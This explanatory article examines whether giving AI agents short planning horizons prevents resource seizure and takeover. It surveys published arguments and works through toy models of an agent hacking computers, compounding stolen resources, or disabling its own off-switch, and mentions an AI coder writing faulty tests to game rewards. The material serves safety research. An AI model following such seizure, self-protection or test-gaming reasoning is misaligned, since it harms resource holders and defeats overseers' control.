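# Rapid resource seizure by AI systems with short planning horizons

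## What a planning horizon is and what it is expected to limit

An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it weighs outcomes when choosing a plan. An agent is any system that acts in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, a chess program, or AI software that books flights and writes code. One proposed safeguard for advanced AI is to keep this horizon short, on the reasoning that a system with nothing to gain after this evening has no use for a plan whose benefits arrive next year. The plans that most worry people who study AI risk involve resource seizure, which means taking control of money, computers, energy, matter or institutions without their holders' consent.

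### Why resources help with almost any goal

The expectation that an AI system built for a harmless job would want power rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would benefit from the same means, such as resources and survival. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) illustrates this with two people, one who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two become rivals for it. Similarly, more computers, more money and not being switched off would all help software whose goal is to prove theorems or sell shoes.

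In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) hypothesizes that an agent would by default have reason to gain and keep power if it plans using a model of the world that represents fairly accurately what doing so would bring. The reason is that power helps the agent pursue its objectives. Carlsmith contrasts this with ordinary technological accidents: a power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup.

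Grace stresses that the thesis applies most clearly to a utility maximiser, an agent that always takes whichever action scores best on a fixed measure of outcomes, given its beliefs. No physical system can fully be one, because the computation is intractable. Grace imagines a machine that keeps a house tidy using a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north if it is in the hallway. It never searches for new ways to keep the house tidy, such as gaining influence over the housing market. If future AI systems resemble that machine, they may have only a weak tendency to seek resources, whatever their planning horizon. The hard case for limiting resource seizure with a short horizon is therefore a capable planner that searches widely for the best plan.

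In a note, Grace allows two exceptions even for the maximiser. These are an agent with a satiable goal, which it can fully meet with limited resources, and an agent that cares only about the near future. The safeguard is designed around the second exception. An agent that seeks resources as a means to its goal needs time to acquire them and more time to use them. If the goal ends before it can use them, the effort is wasted.

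### Deadlines, discounting, episodes and myopia

There are several ways to make an agent short-sighted, and they behave differently.

The simplest is a fixed deadline, T. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, supplies a formal version. Agent and environment interact in cycles. In each cycle the agent acts and then receives a perception, part of which is a number, the reward. An agent with a lifetime of T cycles (Hutter writes m) chooses the policy, or rule for acting on any given history, that makes the total

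r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

as large as possible, or the expected total if the environment is uncertain. Reward in the last cycle counts exactly as much as reward in the first, and anything later counts for nothing. An agent of this kind has a time-bounded goal: a goal that assigns no value to anything after a fixed deadline. Hutter's motive for the cut-off was mathematical, since without it the total might not settle on any value. Safety did not come into it.

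A fixed deadline T gets nearer, so ten cycles before T, the agent has only ten cycles of reward left to influence. With a moving window, the agent always looks the same distance ahead and so never reaches the end of the window.

The second device is the discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step into the future reduces the value of a reward. Counting from the present step, the agent maximises

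r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If the reward is 1 at every step, this sum comes to 1/(1−γ), which is the agent's effective horizon. With γ = 0.9 it is 10 steps, and with γ = 0.99, 100 steps. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away has a little under 1%. The weight never reaches zero, so a large enough reward can make up for any delay, whereas an agent with a fixed deadline gives no weight to rewards after it, however large.

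A myopic agent optimises only over a very short horizon, at the extreme a single step. A single-step horizon corresponds to a discount factor of γ = 0, so only the immediate reward counts. An agent with this horizon will not accept even a slightly smaller reward now to get a much larger one a step later.

Developers who train an agent by reward typically divide its experience into episodes, such as one game or one coding task, and add up the reward within each. Hutter treats environments with independent episodes as a special case, in which nothing done in one episode affects the next. Episodes in real environments are less independent, since a file saved or a password copied during one may still be there in the next. Training that adds up reward only within the episode gives the agent no credit for these lasting effects. The trained system may still care about what happens after the episode,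 because the goal it ends up with can differ from the scoring rule.

### One agent, several horizons

Suppose an agent earns one point for every page it translates. It can translate 10 pages an hour on its own computer. It could also spend some hours breaking into other people's machines, translating nothing during that time, and then translate 100 pages an hour. Those hours are the seizure time, the time needed to gain a resource and make it usable for the goal. The table shows how many pages the agent finishes by the deadline.

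| Deadline | Works honestly | Seizes machines first (5 hours) | Seizes machines first (30 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 40 | 0 | 350 |
| 6 hours | 60 | 100 | 550 |
| 24 hours | 240 | 1,900 | 2,350 |

The agent's goal and abilities are the same throughout each column. When the break-in takes five hours, an agent with a four-hour deadline translates, and an agent with a six-hour deadline breaks in. The switch happens at a deadline of about 5 hours 33 minutes. When the break-in takes half an hour, the switch happens at about 33 minutes, so an agent with a four-hour deadline also breaks in.

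In general, if seizing resources takes s hours and multiplies the agent's speed by k, the agent gets more done by seizing them when the deadline is more than s × k/(k−1) hours away. That threshold is 2s if speed doubles and about 1.01s if it increases a hundredfold. So whether a deadline such as four hours is short or long depends on how fast the agent can take resources and use them.

An agent that discounts future rewards can still carry out a plan that takes longer than its effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). Suppose the agent acts in hourly steps with no deadline, and the break-in takes five hours. At γ = 0.5, the effective horizon is 2 hours, and honest work is worth 20 points against about 6 for seizure. At γ = 0.7, the effective horizon is about 3.3 hours, and honest work is worth 33 points against 56 for seizure, so the agent breaks in. A hard deadline of 3.3 hours would have ruled the plan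 out. A horizon set by discounting therefore needs a wider safety margin than a hard deadline of the same length.

The example leaves out much that matters in practice, most importantly the chance of failure. If the five-hour break-in succeeds half the time, and failure means no pages at all, the deadline at which seizing becomes the better choice moves only to 6 hours 15 minutes. If it succeeds one time in ten, seizing is never the better choice at any deadline, because the one-in-ten odds cancel the tenfold gain in speed. A goal that can be fully met also changes the result. If the client has only 40 pages, an honest agent with four hours finishes them all and has no use for more machines.

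### Running time, thinking and the "time horizon" of capability reports

An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it cares about outcomes, which is different from how long it runs, though the two are easily confused. In Hutter's model they are equal, because the agent counts reward over its whole lifetime, but outside the model they can differ. A thermostat may run for thirty years while responding only to the current temperature. A person with a week to live may spend it on a will that governs an estate for decades. Software can also have effects after it stops running, by leaving instructions or copies of itself on other machines. Switching an AI system off every evening therefore does not give it a one-day planning horizon, because a system with long-range goals can still work toward them each day.

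The amount of thinking an agent does is also separate from its planning horizon. Two agents may both care only about the next hour, while one reasons a thousand times as much as the other in that hour. Carlsmith notes that neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, whereas modern chips run at about two billion cycles a second. Those figures do not translate directly into speed of thought, but they give some idea of how much thinking could fit into a short time. It therefore matters whether a designer measures the horizon in hours, reasoning or actions.

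Today, a planning horizon is most often confused with the "time horizon" in reports on AI capability, a phrase made popular by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs for it, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR warns that the figure measures a task's difficulty, not how long an AI agent can act on its own. The figure also doesn't measure how far ahead the model cares about outcomes, so a model could complete very long tasks and place no value on anything after tonight.

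Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, as of November 2026, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a plausible systematic error in the human timings would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly change the doubling time. The horizon also depends on how much the model reasons. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the same model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer without writing out any reasoning, though on a different set of tasks.

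The capability figure does bear on planning horizons in one respect, because METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, an agent would take eight hours to finish a task that takes a skilled human forty, so a week of human work would fit inside a one-day deadline. The capability figure also does not cap the total amount of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many copies of a model could do them side by side. A plan that splits into independent pieces could therefore be very large even if every piece is short.

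### The question a deadline leaves open

One view is that requiring a plan to pay off by a deadline keeps it from being drastic, because seizing resources uses up time that an agent with a short horizon would do better to spend on its task. Critics answer that a deadline limits when a plan must pay off but not how drastic it can be, so a fast system running many copies might still seize a great deal within hours or days. Others hold that a short horizon can work, but only if there is also a limit on what the agent can reach before the deadline.

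## The case that a short horizon removes the reason to seize resources

The argument for short horizons starts from how time pressure affects anyone with a goal. Grace gives the example of a person playing a timed chess game. If the player cares most about winning that game, it makes no sense to leave the board and build up resources to invest in playing better. The improvement would come after the game had ended, and the time spent on it would run down the player's clock.

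Grace concludes that an AI system needs long-term goals to be dangerous in this way. People could train for such goals on purpose, or the goals could arise by accident. Grace doubts that many people will want systems with such goals, since people often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead. Grace is less sure about accidents, because training a system on fairly short-term goals might produce very long-term ones, but it is not clear that it would.

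The point about human planning rules out less than the chess example does. The chess player is safe because the game ends within hours, but a five-year goal is well within the range people care about, and five years leaves time for a great deal of resource seizure.

### Time to take power and time to use it

Carlsmith later made this idea an explicit condition in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* The essay lists what would have to be true before an AI system sought power in the way that leads to loss of control. The system must choose its actions by making plans, carry those plans out, and consider plans that involve "going rogue" (gaining power in harmful ways its developers did not intend). It must care about outcomes in the world, and going rogue must be its best option overall. It must also have an "adequate time horizon", meaning that it cares about outcomes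 far enough ahead to leave time both to gain the power and to use it.

Suppose someone tells an agent to bring coffee within five minutes. Taking over the world would not help if it took six months. Even a takeover that took four minutes and 59 seconds would not help, because the agent would have no time left to use its new power. Carlsmith's essay gives a more modest example, in which an agent has ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computers might help, but the agent might not have time to hack into them.

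Carlsmith does not specify how short a horizon must be to be safe, but he predicts that many of the worst forms of rogue behaviour, those aimed at large amounts of power, will take "a decent amount of patience". He also observes that many of the tasks people want done are short, though some are not, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio.

The rest of the framework helps explain why a short horizon could work where other safeguards fail. Carlsmith compares a system's best rogue plan with its best ordinary plan. Which one the system chooses depends on how much it values the power it would gain, how likely the rogue plan is to succeed, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, how bad failure would be, and how content it is with the ordinary plan. The example is an employee who has an even chance of successfully stealing about $10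 million from her company. She could be deterred by having to lie, steal and then live on the run, or by the risk of prison.

Little would deter a system that could take over very easily and by many different routes. It would hardly ever fail, and it could pick a route that avoided whatever it disliked doing. Carlsmith points out that even a slight advantage from taking over would then be enough reason to do it. A deadline that falls before the system could use its power removes that advantage, so a short horizon can deter the system even when other deterrents fail. But a system that can take over that easily may also be able to do it quickly enough to use the power before the deadline.

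### "As soon as possible" and "within ten minutes"

Urgency alone does not give an agent a short horizon, as an example from Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* helps to show. Gallow separates the claim that resources would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue them, a distinction often missed in arguments about AI risk. Being a billionaire might help Gallow pursue many ends, but Gallow will not try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and might fail.

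Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It would be irrational for the agent to make itself more intelligent, develop new technology or hoard resources, because all of these would delay the milk.

The example rests on Gallow's proof that whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour one action and infinitely many favour the other. Instrumental convergence can therefore only be a claim about what is likely. Gallow's model of an agent with randomly selected desires shows a bias toward actions that leave more choices open later. Keeping choices open can overlap with gaining resources, but it is not the same thing. A goal that ends soon leaves fewer later choices to keep open.

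However, the goal in the milk example tells the agent to hurry without setting a time after which milk no longer matters. After delivering the milk, the agent still can't be certain that it succeeded, because it might have picked up the wrong carton or its memory might be faulty. If it found a mistake an hour later, it could go back to the shop, and a late delivery would still be worth something. So checking has some value, and the agent has nothing better to do. An agent that is 99.9% sure of success can still raise that probability by up to a tenth of a percentage point, and it might use any number of computers to do so. This worry goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Carlsmith recalls its example of an AI system that has to make only one paperclip and takes over the world to be extra sure that it has done so.

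Changing the goal to "deliver a quart of milk within the next ten minutes" removes the reason to seize resources. After ten minutes, the agent may not be sure whether the milk arrived, but nothing it discovers then can improve the result, because late milk is worth nothing. Checking is useful only while there is time to fix a mistake. If the milk arrives after four minutes, the agent has six minutes left to check it, which is probably too little time to turn the planet into computers for more checking.

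The goal also has to be satiable, because an agent trying to get "as much milk as possible within ten minutes" would have a use for every truck it could seize in that time.

A repeating goal, such as making exactly ten million paperclips every year, can also give an agent a reason not to seize resources, but only as long as it expects human resistance to succeed. Seizing the planet to recount this year's paperclips could provoke that resistance and ruin next year's production. This risk deters the agent only because it cares about next year and every year after that.

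### Building the deadline into the goal

An agent with a plain deadline has no reason either to act or to stop acting after time T. A designer can give it a reason to stop by adding a second goal that takes over when the first ends.

An ordinary utility function scores a whole history of the world, however long. A time-bounded utility function has a start time and an end time, and it scores only the stretch of history between them. Let U₁ score the task from time 0 to time T, and let U₂ score the single step from T to T+1. Because U₁ ends exactly where U₂ begins, the designer can join them by cutting the history at T, scoring each piece with its own function and adding the two scores:

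U(history from 0 to T+1) = U₁(history from 0 to T) + U₂(history from T to T+1)

U₁ is the total reward for the task. The reward at each step has to lie between a lowest value a and a highest value b, so the best and worst possible totals differ by at most

D = T × (b − a)

U₂ is worth C × D points if the agent has shut down, meaning it has entered a state it can never leave, and zero if it has not. The designer chooses C, which is greater than 1. The penalty for still running at T is losing these points.

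The proof that an optimal agent will stop compares two policies. The cautious policy is certain to shut down by T but may do the task as badly as possible. The other does the task as well as possible but shuts down by T only with probability p. Switching to the cautious policy loses at most D points on the task and gains (1 − p) × C × D points in expected payment. The gain is larger than the loss whenever 1 − p is more than 1/C, so an optimal agent shuts down by T with probability at least 1 − 1/C.

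The agent that earns a point for each translated page could translate up to 100 pages an hour on stolen machines, so over six hours D is 600. With C = 1,000, shutting down earns it 600,000 points. A trick that earned all 600 task points but added a 1% risk of missing the shutdown would lose the agent 6,000 points in expected shutdown reward, so the agent would not use it. The designer has to set b high enough to cover what the agent could do with stolen machines. If the designer assumed the honest rate of 10 pages an hour, the shutdown reward would be only 60,000 points, or 100 times the true D, and the guaranteed probability of shutdown would fall from 99.9% to 99%.

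The agent has no reason to change this goal along the way. At any moment, the remaining joined function differs from the original only by a part that has already happened, which the agent cannot change. It also gains nothing by tampering with its clock, since a wrong clock could make it miss the reward. Real uncertainty about the time is a separate problem.

A timer is also easier to design than an off switch. A person decides when to press a switch, so an agent may gain by influencing that person, whereas T arrives whatever the agent does. But the timer gives people no control before T, and until then the agent may still have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

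The proof assumes that at least one policy is certain to shut down by T, which no physical machine can guarantee. If the best available policy fails with a small probability ε, an optimal agent's chance of shutting down will be within 1/C of the best possible. But the agent also has a reason to reduce ε, which is worth up to ε × C × D points. If ε is one in a million, that is a thousandth of D when C is 1,000, but a thousand times D when C is a billion. In the second case, the agent might neglect its task and seize resources to be sure of shutting down. A designer should therefore keep C well below 1/ε and accept a slightly weaker guarantee.

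To train an agent for such a goal, developers can give it the current time as an input and calculate the value of each situation by working backwards from the final step. Nothing after that step counts, so the future has zero value at that point. The value of the future one step earlier depends only on the final step, and so on back to the start. But the guarantee holds only if the agent maximises the joined function exactly. Training produces an approximation, and in situations unlike those it trained on, the system might pursue a goal with no time limit.

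### Tiny risks and an enormous future

A deadline matters most for how an agent treats very small risks. Suppose an agent has no deadline, does not discount, and could earn 10²⁰ points over the whole future. A one-in-a-billion chance that people will switch it off lowers its expected total by 100 billion points. If its present task is worth 100 points, it should drop the task and deal with the risk, and one way to do that is to take control of everyone who could reach the switch.

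For the translating agent with six hours and at most 600 points at stake, the same risk lowers its expected score by less than a millionth of a point. One second of honest translation is worth about 0.003 points, so the agent would lose more by spending that second on protecting itself than it could gain. A large risk would still matter to it. Almost any risk, however small, can give an agent without a deadline a reason for takeover. But a robot that cares only about folding laundry for the next ten minutes has no reason to start a takeover that needs a day.

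### Planning only a few steps ahead

A fixed deadline suits a task that ends, but many useful machines have to keep running. For these, *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that acts indefinitely but never plans more than N steps ahead. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system that can match or exceed humans at general problem solving.

The agent learns from experience to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions. At each step it uses these predictions to build a "planning world", a simulation that starts from the present situation and ends after N steps. It finds the policy that would earn the most reward in the simulation, takes the action that policy specifies, observes what happens, and builds a new planning world. Holtman calls the simulation counterfactual because the designer has deliberately made it inaccurate by having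 it end after N steps, when the real world continues.

Holtman notes that an agent that plans only N steps ahead will never invest in new capabilities that take longer than that to pay off. This makes it easier for its overseers to interpret its actions and foresee bad outcomes. Mistakes in how the reward function values the far future also have no immediate effect on safety. And if humans had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

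This design uses a moving window, which gives the agent more chances to seize resources than a deadline of the same length. In the translation example, an agent with a six-hour deadline has reason to start the five-hour break-in only during its first 27 minutes, because after that too little time remains. An agent with a six-hour window has reason to start whenever an opportunity comes up, and it can build on what it has already taken. A business that makes only investments that pay back within a month can still grow very large. Similarly, an agent with a short window could accumulate a great deal through a series of quick seizures without planning the series.

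For another design, Holtman proposes a separate limit on running time that stops the agent after a set number of steps. The planning world leaves out this stop, so the agent plans as though nothing will stop it and has no direct incentive to prevent the stop. The shutdown payment, by contrast, makes the agent want to stop. Holtman acknowledges that indirect incentives remain. For example, an agent that plans to threaten people into helping it may be able to make its threats more effective by first blocking access to its stop button.

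### Whether short-term systems would be useful enough

A short horizon will protect few people if systems with long horizons are much more useful, because companies and governments will then build those instead. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that this need not happen. Their examples of short-term goals are winning a chess game, designing a bridge and writing software to a specification, while a ten-year company strategy is a long-term goal. Their distinction covers more than the planning horizon, because long-term goals in their sense involve planning on a scale of time, complexity and number of agents comparable to taking over the world.

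Barak and Edelman argue that loss of control requires both that a powerful AI system with long-term goals exists and that, in several key domains, only systems with long-term goals are powerful. If the second condition fails, a scheming system with long-term goals would face people aided by equally capable short-term systems. Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that long-term AI can exist, and they dispute the second condition.

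Part of the case is that extra intelligence will help less with long-range strategy than with engineering, if predicting business and politics is like predicting the weather. Better models forecast tomorrow's weather much more accurately than simple rules do, but the advantage shrinks as the forecast extends further ahead. Barak and Edelman support this argument with Swedish army test scores, on which chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2. This evidence is weak because the scores reflect which people get which jobs, and they don't show how well a mind far outside the human range would run a company.

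The case also depends on how systems are trained. A system rewarded only at the end of a long series of actions, each of which might lead to a dead end, will seldom reach the reward and will learn little. With a 5% chance of a dead end at each step, it gets through 20 steps about 36% of the time, but through 200 steps only about once in 28,000 attempts. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives. They add that such training will not reliably produce a long-term goal unless pursuing that goal also helps with the short-term objective.

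Barak and Edelman illustrate this with an AI programmer that earns a reward each time its code passes a set of tests. Once in use, it also writes the tests for its own future work. They argue that it would not deliberately write a faulty test, accepting a low reward for that task to collect easy rewards on later ones, because training rewarded each task separately and so it never learned to give up reward on one task for the sake of another. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, behaved in this way after learning to predict one word or word fragment at a time. If it had been maximising its total score over a long text, it could have written "blah" over and over, doing badly at first and then predicting each repetition almost perfectly, but it did not.

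Some of the essay now looks dated. It says training by reward has had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, but leading models can now finish software tasks that take people a week. Long tasks have thus been less of an obstacle than the argument about dead ends suggests. This is not evidence of long-term goals, but it does affect the example of the AI programmer. If developers score a whole project as one episode, training would encourage the AI to write a faulty test early on for a later gain, because doing so raises the total score.

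Barak and Edelman concede in a footnote that training in short episodes could produce long-term goals by accident. They expect avoiding this to be easier than giving the right values to a system meant to care about the long term. Carlsmith also takes the possibility seriously, and gives the example of a system that learns to be harmless and so might come to care about preventing harm in the distant future.

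Both works nevertheless describe how short-horizon systems could help guard against more dangerous ones. Barak and Edelman suggest using them to monitor other AI systems and protect computers from hacking. Carlsmith observes that looking for hidden weaknesses in code, or judging whether a proposed action is suspicious, does not seem to require planning far ahead.

### Regulating long-term planners

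Some proposals for regulation also use a long planning horizon to identify dangerous systems. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should prepare for AI systems that nobody can test safely. They are mainly concerned with what they call long-term planning agents. An advanced system that maximises reward over a long period, and that expects people to withhold the reward at some point, has a strong incentive to remove those people's control over the reward. Cohen and colleagues propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and tightly control the resources needed to build them.

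The paper defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Michael Cohen, the paper's lead author, said on the Center for AI Policy podcast that some agents that fit this definition would be harmless or even "magnificent", but that nobody yet knows how to build those and avoid the others. He thinks tests cannot establish whether an agent is safe, because giving a capable agent a real opportunity to escape is too dangerous, and an agent that recognises a fake opportunity can behave well until its developers release it.

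The proposal by Cohen and colleagues combines two criteria, horizon and capability, so a highly capable agent with a short horizon would fall outside the ban. Other proposals use different criteria. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill in the US Congress, describes the systems to be banned by their abilities, including the ability to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) agrees with Cohen and colleagues that long-term planners are especially dangerous, but objects that the only specific measure of capability they suggest is the amount of computation used in training, which misses abilities that come from reasoning after training. Osogami would instead limit how many actions in a row an agent may take on its own.

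Cohen said on a podcast that legislators should write the definition of a long-term planning agent into law. The definition sets no minimum planning horizon, so a regulator would have to choose one. A one-month threshold would exempt an agent with a one-week horizon, and that exemption is safe only if seizing resources and using them takes longer than a week.

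## The case that a horizon limits when a plan pays off and not how forceful it is

Critics of short horizons accept that an agent with five minutes to fetch coffee has no use for a takeover that needs six months, but they worry about harmful plans that need only three minutes. Carlsmith, who thinks myopia "might well help", conceded in 2021 that even a short span can be enough to do a lot of harm, especially for an extremely capable system, and that which spans are "short enough to be safe" depends on what an agent can do in them.

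The argument has five premises.

1. An agent with a time-bounded goal chooses the plan that it expects to achieve most before the deadline.
2. With more money, computers or helpers, it can usually achieve more per hour.
3. Taking resources is therefore worthwhile whenever the extra output in the time left outweighs the output lost while taking them.
4. The deadline removes all value after it but adds no penalty for anything the agent does before it. Theft or violence counts against a plan only if it slows the plan down or makes it more likely to fail.
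5. How long a seizure takes depends on the agent's abilities and on how well people guard what they own, and setting a deadline changes neither.

If these premises hold, a deadline rules out only slow plans, however forceful the fast ones are. Defenders of short horizons can reply that some goals gain little from extra resources, or that an agent may object to theft itself. But their main reply depends on the assumption that nothing large can be taken quickly, which they would have to recheck for every more capable system.

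### A laundry robot that protects itself first

The robot that cares only about folding laundry for the next ten minutes has no reason to begin a takeover that needs a day. But suppose it could spend two minutes making sure that nobody switches it off, perhaps by locking the door and disabling the remote control. It would then have eight minutes left for folding, so it would give up a fifth of its output to be sure of the rest. If it puts the risk of an early shutdown above 20%, protecting itself is the better plan.

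The 20% threshold applies if a shutdown would prevent all ten minutes of folding. If a shutdown is equally likely at any moment, the robot loses only half its folding on average, and someone might also switch it off while it is still locking the door. The threshold then rises to about 59%. A robot in an ordinary home would have little reason to expect a risk as high as either figure.

However, the risk threshold depends on how quickly the robot can protect itself. On the simpler assumption, the threshold equals the time needed for protection divided by the horizon. A robot with a ten-minute horizon that could secure itself in ten seconds would do so at any risk above 1.7%. A robot that needed two minutes but cared about a whole day of folding would act on a risk of 0.14%.

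### One seizure before the deadline

The same comparison works for taking resources. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. An agent has a horizon T. A seizure takes time s, succeeds with probability q, and multiplies the agent's output by m. If it fails, the agent achieves nothing. Working honestly at a rate of r per hour, the agent achieves rT. By seizing resources first, it can expect q × m × r × (T − s). Seizing is the better plan when

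s/T < 1 − 1/(qm)

This is the rule from the translation example, adjusted for the chance of failure. The rate of work and the unit of time cancel out, leaving only the ratio of seizure time to horizon. If the seizure succeeds half the time and multiplies output by 20, then qm is 10, and any seizure that takes less than 90% of the horizon increases expected output.

| Chance of success | Output multiplied by | Share of the horizon a seizure can take and still pay | With a ten-minute horizon | With a ten-year horizon |
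|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 44% | 4.4 minutes | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 3 | 33% | 3.3 minutes | 3.3 years |
| 50% | 20 | 90% | 9 minutes | 9 years |
| 10% | 20 | 50% | 5 minutes | 5 years |
| 5% | 20 | Never pays | – | – |
| 5% | 1,000 | 98% | 9.8 minutes | 9.8 years |

The laundry robot is a special case. If it faces a risk p of losing everything, protection that is certain to work multiplies its expected output by 1/(1 − p), and the formula reduces to s/T < p.

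The horizon still matters, because a seizure that takes an hour is useless to an agent with a ten-minute horizon. But a short horizon only rules out slow plans, so it rules out the most forceful plans only if they are slow.

Suppose the translating agent can choose among three targets. It can hijack a neighbour's computer in ten minutes, which is certain to double its speed. It can break into a company's servers in two hours, with a 50% chance of a twentyfold speedup. Or it can spend eight hours attacking a large cloud provider, with a 10% chance of a thousandfold speedup. If its horizon is under 20 minutes, the agent translates honestly. If its horizon is between 20 minutes and about two and a half hours, it hijacks the neighbour's computer. With a horizon from there up to about 8 hours 40 minutes, it attacks the company, and with any longer horizon it attacks the cloud provider.

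With these targets, a shorter horizon makes the agent milder, as defenders expect, because the bigger targets take longer to seize. But if the provider could be seized in one hour, an agent with a horizon of little more than an hour would try to seize it immediately. How quickly an AI system could seize computers, money or physical things is an empirical question.

### Resources that help to take more resources

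Resources from one seizure can help an agent gain more. Stolen computers can help break into other computers, and money can earn more money. In a second illustrative model, the agent's stock of resources grows exponentially while the agent puts all of it into growth, multiplying by about 2.7 in each growth time τ (tau). At every moment the agent can divide its resources between growth and its goal, and it aims to get as much done for the goal as possible by time T.

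Suppose τ is one hour and the resources are computers, so that an hour of one computer's effort gains the agent roughly one more computer. With three hours left, the extra computer can do three hours of work on the goal, in return for the one hour spent gaining it. With half an hour left, it can do only half an hour of work, so gaining it is a waste. Gaining computers and working on the goal are equally good uses of effort when exactly τ remains. The best plan is therefore to reinvest everything until T − τ and then spend everything on the goal, and no plan that divides resources between the two does better.

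This is a standard kind of problem in optimal control, the mathematics of choosing the best actions over time, which economists use to study saving. In *Optimal Economic Growth Problems with High Values of Total Factor Productivity*, Huong (2020) models an economy with a fixed end date in which output is proportional to capital and benefit is proportional to consumption.

By the time the agent switches to its goal, its stock has multiplied by e^(T/τ − 1), where e is about 2.718. The table shows the results when τ is one hour.

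| Horizon | Time spent only on growth | Stock multiplies by | Work done on the goal, compared with never investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour or less | None | 1 | The same |
| 2 hours | 1 hour | 2.7 | 1.4 times |
| 5 hours | 4 hours | 55 | 11 times |
| 10 hours | 9 hours | 8,100 | 810 times |
| 20 hours | 19 hours | 180 million | 9 million times |

A shorter horizon reduces the agent's final stock but doesn't make the growth phase any gentler. In the table, each hour cut from the horizon divides the final stock by 2.7, so halving the horizon from ten hours to five reduces the growth from 8,100-fold to 55-fold. But for nine of its ten hours, an agent with a ten-hour horizon behaves exactly like one with a hundred hours and does no work on its goal. The deadline prevents growth entirely only when it is shorter than τ.

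Economists call a similar effect the turnpike property. HET Website's *Optimal Growth* describes it in a standard model of saving, where moving the end date further away makes the best path more closely resemble the best path with no end date. Someone watching the agent during its first nine hours would therefore see no sign that it had a deadline.

The model also shows how a safe horizon can become unsafe even if its length stays the same. With a horizon of ten hours and a growth time of twelve, the agent never invests. If better hacking skills reduce the growth time to five hours, the agent's stock grows 2.7-fold. With a growth time of one hour, it grows 8,100-fold, and with a growth time of half an hour, it grows 180 million-fold.

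An agent with a moving planning window, as in Holtman's design, would keep gathering resources and never start its task. If it always looks ten hours ahead, it is always ten hours from the end of its plan, so its best choice at every step is to reinvest.

### Effects that outlast the deadline

Both models assume that the agent uses what it takes before time runs out, but it could also trade those resources away. The laundry robot gains nothing from events an hour from now, while people and other AI systems may care about them a great deal. One of them could help with the folding now in exchange for a stolen password, or for a program that the robot leaves behind to keep gathering resources. The robot gets this help within its ten minutes, but the seizure it began may continue for years. A group of short-horizon agents could even trade with one another in a way that adds up to a long-term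 pursuit of power, though none of them plans that far ahead.

Something similar could happen without any trade. If the robot's task is to imitate people who plan for the long term, doing the task well includes copying the steps they take to gain influence.

On the other hand, an agent with a short horizon has no reason to hold on to power. Carlsmith suggests that myopic agents are more likely to give up a form of power once they are done with it, whereas agents with long horizons would want to keep it. That would make recovery easier, provided the damage can be undone and nobody else has seized that power in the meantime.

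### Resistance and diminishing returns

The models leave out resistance, diminishing returns, goals that the agent can fully meet, and costs that the agent cares about, any of which could stop a seizure.

Resistance lowers the chance that a seizure succeeds. In the model of a single seizure, an attempt to multiply resources by m is unattractive at any horizon if defenders keep its chance of success below 1/m. The larger the gain, the larger the share of attempts they have to defeat. They have to defeat more than 95% for a twentyfold gain and more than 99.9% for a thousandfold gain.

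In the growth model, suppose the agent has a 39% chance, in each hour of growth, of being caught and losing everything. With a growth time of one hour and a horizon of ten hours, the best plan is still to grow for eight hours. The agent has less than a 2% chance of getting that far, but if it does, it has nearly 3,000 times its original stock and two hours to use it. Its expected output is about 109 hours of work on its original resources, compared with 10 for honest work. Growth stops being worthwhile only when the chance of capture reaches about 59% an hour. The agent's willingness to gamble comes from the assumption that it maximises expected output, with twice as much output always being twice as good.

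An agent has no reason to avoid a response that arrives after its deadline, so defenders who need two days to notice a theft do not deter an agent that cares only about the next ten hours.

Diminishing returns can weaken the motive more reliably. If a fifth of a task has to be done in strict sequence, no number of extra computers can make it go more than five times faster. With an even chance of success, a seizure is then worthwhile only if it takes less than 60% of the horizon, even if the agent gains a million computers. The agent can also run out of targets. If only 500 computers are open to attack, an agent with a growth time of one hour has them all after a little over six hours and then turns to its task. That is still a large theft, but people can limit its size by reducing the number of computers with weak security.

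### Goals that can be fully met

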